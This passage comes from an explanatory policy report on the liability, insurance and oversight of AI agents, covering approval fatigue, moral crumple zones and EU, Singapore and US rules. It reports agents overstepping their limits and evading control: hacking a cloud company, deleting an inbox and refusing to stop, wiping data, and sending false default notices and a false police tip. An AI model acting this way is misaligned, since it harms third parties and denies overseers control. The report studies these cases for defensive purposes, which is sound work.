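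Insurers' caution is understandable with so little record of past losses. If an insurer thinks the yearly chance of a $200,000 claim is between 0.2% and 4%, the premium needed just to cover expected claims is between $400 and $8,000 a year. An agent at $50 a month costs $600 a year, so at the upper end the insurance would cost more than ten times as much as the software. Published cheating rates help somewhat in comparing models, but they don't show how much a particular failure would cost.

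Agents that share a model can also fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms for $200,000 each, and each firm has a 2% chance of a claim each year. If the errors are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, or $4 million, and will very rarely see more than 35. If one faulty model update would cause every error at once, the insurer faces a 2% chance of 1,000 claims, or $200 million, and a 98% chance of none. The average is still $4 million, but an insurer with $30 million in reserve would comfortably survive the first case and would go bankrupt in the second if the faulty update happened. If a legislature made cover compulsory before insurers could handle such losses, insurers might refuse to sell it, and the requirement would in effect ban the agents.

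Insurance may also weaken deterrence, because a company with full cover no longer pays for its agent's mistakes. Insurers respond by raising premiums after a claim or by setting conditions, such as requiring human approval before an agent sends a legal notice. In some American states, including California, public policy prevents insurers from covering punitive damages. In those states, a multiplied award would do little to deter a company without money, and the victim could count on the insurer only for the $200,000.

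### The case against liability without fault

Ramakrishnan raises the concern that heavier liability could discourage companies from disclosing what goes wrong. For example, if outsiders trace one case in four and the award is $200,000, a company that stays silent pays $50,000 on average, while one that reports its own agent pays the full $200,000. Anthropic searched its own records, found the false tip and told the police. If nobody there had looked, the police might never have learned where the tip came from.

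Negligence discourages disclosure in another way, because a report of past failures helps a claimant prove that the next one was foreseeable. Such a report helps the claimant less under strict liability, where foreseeability matters less. The multiplier can also be adjusted to reward honesty. A company that promptly reports its own agent has made tracing certain, so it should pay only the $200,000. A company that hides has a one-in-four chance of paying $800,000, so it also expects to pay $200,000 on average, and any extra penalty for concealment makes reporting cheaper. This works only if the company believes that the courts would give it the lower figure.

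Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes giving companies immunity from liability if they accept independent audits and publish information about their systems. That might produce more openness than the threat of damages. But a customer who lost a contract because of an agent's actions would bear the loss, unless the immunity came with a compensation fund.

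A second objection is that strict liability might stop companies from building useful agents. A developer would pay for all the harm its agents do but collect only part of the benefit, because customers and the wider public gain more from a good agent than the price they pay. Some worthwhile agents would then be unprofitable. Small companies would suffer most, since a single claim could bankrupt them. The objection is strong for medical or scientific agents, whose benefits spread far beyond the buyer, but weaker for software that chases unpaid invoices, where most of the gain goes to the firm that buys it. If an agent deserves public support, a government can also subsidise it directly, without leaving the customers it harms to bear the losses.

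The model's developer may also be too far removed from the harm to prevent it. The company that trained the invoice agent's model could not see the shared folder with the old price list, and a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot tell who is using them. Axios gives the example of a business that builds an agent on an open model, runs it on a cloud service and harms another company. Making the model's developer pay would compensate the victim, but the developer could do little to prevent similar cases except train all its models to be more cautious or stop publishing them. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, says that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the underlying model.

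Both descriptions fit some failures. A tendency to ignore a "no access" banner comes from training, which only the model developer can change. A missing approval step comes from the agent maker's design, and an outdated price list comes from the deployer. Lior thinks the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that the companies that host and deploy their models should bear a share when their choices contribute to the harm. A strict rule could divide responsibility this way if it let the developer recover from a careless deployer part of what it paid. The developer would then bear the loss if the deployer couldn't pay, so it would have a reason to ask its customers for proof of insurance.

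The White House objects to any new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the administration's chief adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better than new regulation. One reason to agree is that general rules about carelessness have adapted to cars, computers and much else. Another is that a statute written in 2026 may describe agents that nobody uses in 2030. At the Senate hearing, Ohm, who wants new legislation, also praised the common law's flexibility. Calo thinks negligence law can push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

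But according to Weil, whom Stanciuc also quotes, an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and "no one could be liable under current law". Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Under existing American law, though, a careful developer is often not liable for what its agent generates, especially when the loss is purely financial. Trahan's draft comes closer to Bessent's principle than existing law does, although Bessent was defending existing law.

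## Oversight duties before, during and after an agent acts

Oversight duties are meant to prevent harm, and a regulator can enforce them before anyone has suffered a loss. A supervisor who had read the first notice of default could have saved the contract, whereas a lawsuit can at best give the invoice firm's customer its money back.

### Before the agent starts

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is among the most detailed official guides for companies that deploy agents. It recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, and never more authority than the person who set it up has. It also recommends controls that make an action impossible over instructions that forbid it. If the invoice firm had let its agent send only a fixed reminder template, the agent could not have sent a notice of default, whatever it had concluded about the debts.

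Somebody also has to be in charge of each agent. IMDA would tie each agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and keep all the identities in one central system. A named person is the safest choice, because people in a department can easily assume that someone else is watching. The firm needs to reassign the agent when the named person leaves.

The firm should then write down which acts need approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that deleting data, moving money and messaging outsiders need not all have the same level of oversight, but that a deployer should explicitly choose a level for each. An office might start with rules like these:

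| Act | Possible rule | What the approver should see |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | A person approves anything that names someone | The full text and the source of each factual claim |
| Contacting strangers | A person approves the first ten messages of any new kind, then a sample | The message, the recipients and the records behind it |
| Filing forms | A person approves every filing with a public authority | The completed form and the source of each answer |
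| Deleting data | A person approves, and the deletion becomes final after 48 hours | What will disappear and whether a separate backup exists |

A list can have gaps. Anthropic's left out ordinary forms, for example, and its model filed a false police tip. To cover such gaps, IMDA suggests blocking any new kind of action for which the deployer has no approval policy.

Requiring a person to approve every action would make most agents pointless. Dayos, a Singapore company whose agent handles its internal IT requests, scored each type of request by how much damage a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo the mistake, and whether a person could realistically review the request. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer later checks a sample. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, such as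 security changes.

Software has to enforce the list, and it can misclassify a tool. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort 120 tools by their consequences, using each tool's name and description. In a simulation, a rule that banned a category of action failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. A small firm with a dozen tools would do better to sort them by hand.

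### While the agent is working

Limits on rate and spending protect people even when nobody is watching. If the invoice agent had been limited to 20 messages an hour in an eight-hour working day, the 400 notices would have taken two and a half days to send. The first angry customers would probably have called before most of the notices went out. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also suggests calling in a person when an agent's costs build up. But a spending limit covers only payments. It would not have stopped the agent that agreed to a sponsorship in Davos, because the harm came from a promise that cost nothing at the time.

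Automated monitoring can alert staff to warning signs, such as repeated attempts to use a tool the agent isn't allowed to use. Someone then has to be able to stop the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting, and did not stop when she told it to. A stop mechanism therefore has to work even when the agent ignores instructions. It has to revoke the agent's passwords and end its running programs, including any helpers and scheduled tasks it has started.

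Even with a good stop control, nobody can react in time to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds, as at PocketOS, so irreversible actions need a check beforehand. The approver may also be asleep, as Alice was when her agent hacked the cloud company. IMDA recommends that the software block the action if it cannot reach the supervisor, which would have meant that Alice missed her class.

### An expiry date for every goal

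An outdated goal can last for years because nobody has to confirm that it still applies. The direct remedy is to give each goal an owner and an end date. When the date passes, the permissions and passwords that go with the goal stop working until the owner renews it, even if the agent doesn't notice that the goal has lapsed.

IMDA comes close to this by recommending that an agent's authority last only for a set time or a single session. Its framework describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a new authorisation that covers only that run and specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer.

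The documents an agent relies on also need dates. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that answers security questionnaires and found that it made mistakes when it relied on expired documents. The company added version and expiry information so that its software would supply only current documents. The invoice firm needed this remedy more than an expiry date on its goal. Because it still wanted fewer unpaid invoices, its staff would have renewed the goal, and the agent would have kept using the cancelled price list.

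How often to renew a goal depends on the harm it could do. Suppose a firm has 20 goals that each run once a week, and a goal is equally likely to become obsolete at any time between renewals. If the owners always notice at the next renewal, the choice looks like this:

| Renewal period | Average obsolete runs before renewal | Most obsolete runs | Renewals a year for 20 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 2 | 4 | 260 |
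| 13 weeks | 6.5 | 13 | 80 |
| 52 weeks | 26 | 52 | 20 |

At 260 renewals a year, someone renews a goal every working day and may soon stop thinking about it. The firm could require renewal every four weeks for agents that write to outsiders and once a year for an agent that only prepares an internal summary. It could also ask the goal's owner to name the people who still use the result, which is harder to do without thinking than answering yes or no.

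A permission that expires halfway through a payroll run can cause trouble, so the software should warn the owner in advance and let the agent finish the current batch. Prohibitions should not expire. If a ban on contacting former customers lapsed because nobody renewed it, the agent would gain a power nobody meant to give it.

### Whether human approval works

Most of these safeguards depend at some point on a person reading a request and refusing a bad one, but recent studies suggest that people often fail to do this.

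Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval before most commands. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone couldn't show how closely people were reading them. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, showed them a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

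An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the human reviewers would hardly have helped, because they refused only six commands that the check allowed. Together they would have stopped 89.6% and let 110 dangerous commands through. Willison accepts that the automated check is better than constant requests for approval but points out that it still misses 11%.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in them. The testers might also have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. But the company's figures from real use suggest that people do read some requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan comes up less often and is easier to judge than a line of code.

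Many people avoid approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

Programmers may be used to clicking through such requests, but other people also approve many of them. Yan recruited 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

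| Action nobody asked for | Approved by people asked about every action (%) | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21 | 48 |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35 | 59 |
| Read private messages | 35 | 74 |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88 | 100 |
| All seven actions | 40 | 67 |

The standing rules were meant to give people more control, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of what the assistant proposed. Their "never" rules blocked every action they covered. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because people who chose "never" did not see those requests. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra help, especially in a simulation where they had nothing to lose. Still, a fifth of the people who reviewed every action let the assistant tell the public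 that they were away from home.

More effort and expertise help, but less than one might hope. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They made at least one extra check in 65 of the 71 cases, but often these checks could not have revealed the problem, such as rerunning the supplied example.

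Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. After seeing their first-round results, they raised their success rate from 28% to 51%, although their confidence hardly changed. They also did better right after the agent had visibly failed, fixing 12 of 24 hidden defects. When the agent did one task correctly between the visible failure and the hidden defect, they fixed one of 11. That last figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but it fits the common finding that people relax when a machine seems reliable. Automation bias is the term researchers use for excessive trust in automated systems.

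A deployer should therefore ban the actions it never wants, use software to catch most other problems, and reserve human review for a few important decisions. Some experienced users already seem to work this way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that these users approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often.

Employers can also test their reviewers. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. But a low rejection rate is hard to interpret, because the agent may be doing good work. Adding an occasional bad request to the queue, as Anthropic did, would show more clearly whether reviewers catch them.

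### The moral crumple zone

If approval fails this often, it can be unfair to blame the person who clicked the button. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving automated systems and found that a person could be blamed despite having little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

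*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of an aircraft they had mostly been supervising rather than flying. Many people saw the pilots as the main cause. Another example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

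The Uber driver had some control and should have been watching. But the company had designed a job in which one person sat for hours waiting for a rare failure, a task people do badly. A supervisor can be partly at fault and still be a crumple zone if attention to her mistake lets everyone else avoid questions about theirs.

An office could easily create the same situation. Suppose the invoice firm gives a clerk one hour to approve 400 notices, or nine seconds each. The clerk sees the customer's name and the amount owed, but not the price list used to calculate it. The manager has also complained about delays. If the notices turn out to be false, the firm can produce a record that the clerk approved all of them.

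A fair duty to supervise would require the employer to give the clerk three things. She needs enough time, perhaps to read ten notices properly. She needs information that could reveal a mistake, which here means the current price list next to each debt. And she needs the power to refuse a notice or stop the agent without being punished for the delay. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) similarly argues that public officials should have real discretion and also face consequences for their mistakes. People in a moral crumple zone face those consequences without having real discretion.

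Taking choices away from a supervisor may not lead people to hold anyone else more responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten emergencies. An AI system limited them to six, four, two or one of the possible responses. Participants held the AI and its developer no more responsible when they had one option than when they had six. An employer or court that judges the same way could overlook whoever took the choices away.

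*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) would place all responsibility on the people who configure an agent. That would protect the clerk, but a junior technician may have configured the agent after being told to have it running by Monday. The duty should fall on whoever decides how much time and money supervision gets, which in most firms is a manager or the company itself. Published failure rates strengthen the case, because a company can no longer reasonably assume that an approval button will stop most mistakes.

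### After something goes wrong

After stopping the agent, the firm should copy its instructions, saved notes and logs before anyone repairs or restarts it. The firm should also quickly ask the company that runs the model to keep its records. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to settle logging and incident notification in their contracts with agent suppliers, since a customer has little leverage after harm has occurred.

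The firm then has to tell the people affected. Waiting for a full explanation would leave 400 customers, or their clients, believing that the customers are in default. The firm can first tell them that the notice was false and that no payment is due, and explain the cause later. The first message should come from a person with a phone number, because the customers have no reason to trust another automated email.

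A correction has to reach everyone who received the false statement. If the customer's client has seen the notice, the firm should write to the client too, with the customer's permission. If an agent has filed a false form, a person should file the correction, because the authority needs someone who can answer questions. One call would have corrected the Philadelphia tip, but the police didn't receive it for more than two months.

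Restoring work is much easier if the agent could never reach the backups. The firm should test those backups before it needs them. Repairing some losses takes a person's time, for example to call a client and explain that a customer was never in default. The firm should offer that help without waiting for a claim, and doing so may be cheaper than a $200,000 lawsuit.

### Singapore's guidance and the EU's postponed duties

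Very little of this oversight is compulsory. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's announcement of 22 January, describes the framework as guidance. IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework sets no penalty for companies that ignore it, though a court could treat it as evidence of what careful companies do.

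The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its main oversight duties do not apply yet. They cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or help the police. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

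These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 26 comes close to a fair supervisory duty, since it requires authority as well as training. It does not expressly mention time to supervise, though a court could read that into "support". Article 14 requires a design that helps people stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, because participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues stayed just as confident after seeing their own mistakes. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* raises a similar doubt about Article 13, which requires deployers to be able to interpret a system's output. An agent's explanation of itself is unreliable, so the paper proposes using only records that other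 software made at the time of the action.

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them. But "serious" mostly means death, major damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. A false tip that a spam filter catches would probably not qualify.

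### Demands and proposals in the United States

The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. In September 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's new AI framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by models they had not yet released. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and the visa applications, one of which dated from May, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, took a firmer tone. They said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm, and that this was "not optional".

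Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, point out that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the reporting mandate or what the penalties would be. A press statement cannot create a fine, but the Super Intelligence Force can still put pressure on companies because its leaders include the head of the FTC and a senior Pentagon official. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, one of its leaders will build a reporting system for AI companies, but the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

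California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Like the EU's rule, the law mainly covers catastrophic risk and physical harm.

Several bills in Congress would go further. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to slow down or shut down their most advanced models. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and developers would have to report certain incidents and preserve records. The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that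 earn at least $500 million a year from them.

The bill would allow penalties of up to $2 million a day for violations and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even the lower penalty could exceed its daily revenue. But the bill is meant for emergencies, and the department would be very unlikely to shut down a model that millions of people use because one customer's agent had sent false invoices.

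The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, covers more ordinary supervision. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write guidelines on monitoring agents, testing their reliability and keeping tamper-proof logs. It also calls on organisations to keep a current inventory of their active agents, which would help them find forgotten ones. NIST began separate work on agent standards in early 2026, but its standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

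Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would cover agents that shop or manage accounts for consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that these agents would have to follow their users' instructions, avoid foreseeable harm and keep auditable records. Providers would register with the FTC, which could remove them from the register or seek civil penalties. NIST would identify or develop standards for permissions that users can limit and withdraw. The bill does not specify who pays when an agent exceeds its permission.

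| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's agent framework | Guidance | Organisations that deploy agents | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, incident reports on powerful models | In force | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
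| California SB 53 | In force | The largest AI developers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand | Official statement | All AI companies | None stated |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Developers of the most advanced models | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying a shutdown order |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed | NIST, and organisations that use agents | Mainly guidelines |
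| AI AGENT Act | Proposed | Providers of consumer agents, and online platforms | Loss of registration, civil penalties |

Some witnesses at the Senate hearing in September wanted more openness than these measures would bring. LaCasse reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked Congress to make developers disclose their incident logs to third parties. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, wanted independent researchers to have the same access as employees.

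These proposals concentrate on developers, who can change how a model behaves for all its users. But the invoice firm used a price list with no expiry date and set no limit on its agent's messages, and a developer's incident log would not have revealed either failure. The firm is too small for the American rules on developers, and debt collection is not on the EU's high-risk list. Unless its contract or its insurer requires better supervision, the firm's main legal reason to supervise the agent better is still the risk that a customer will sue.
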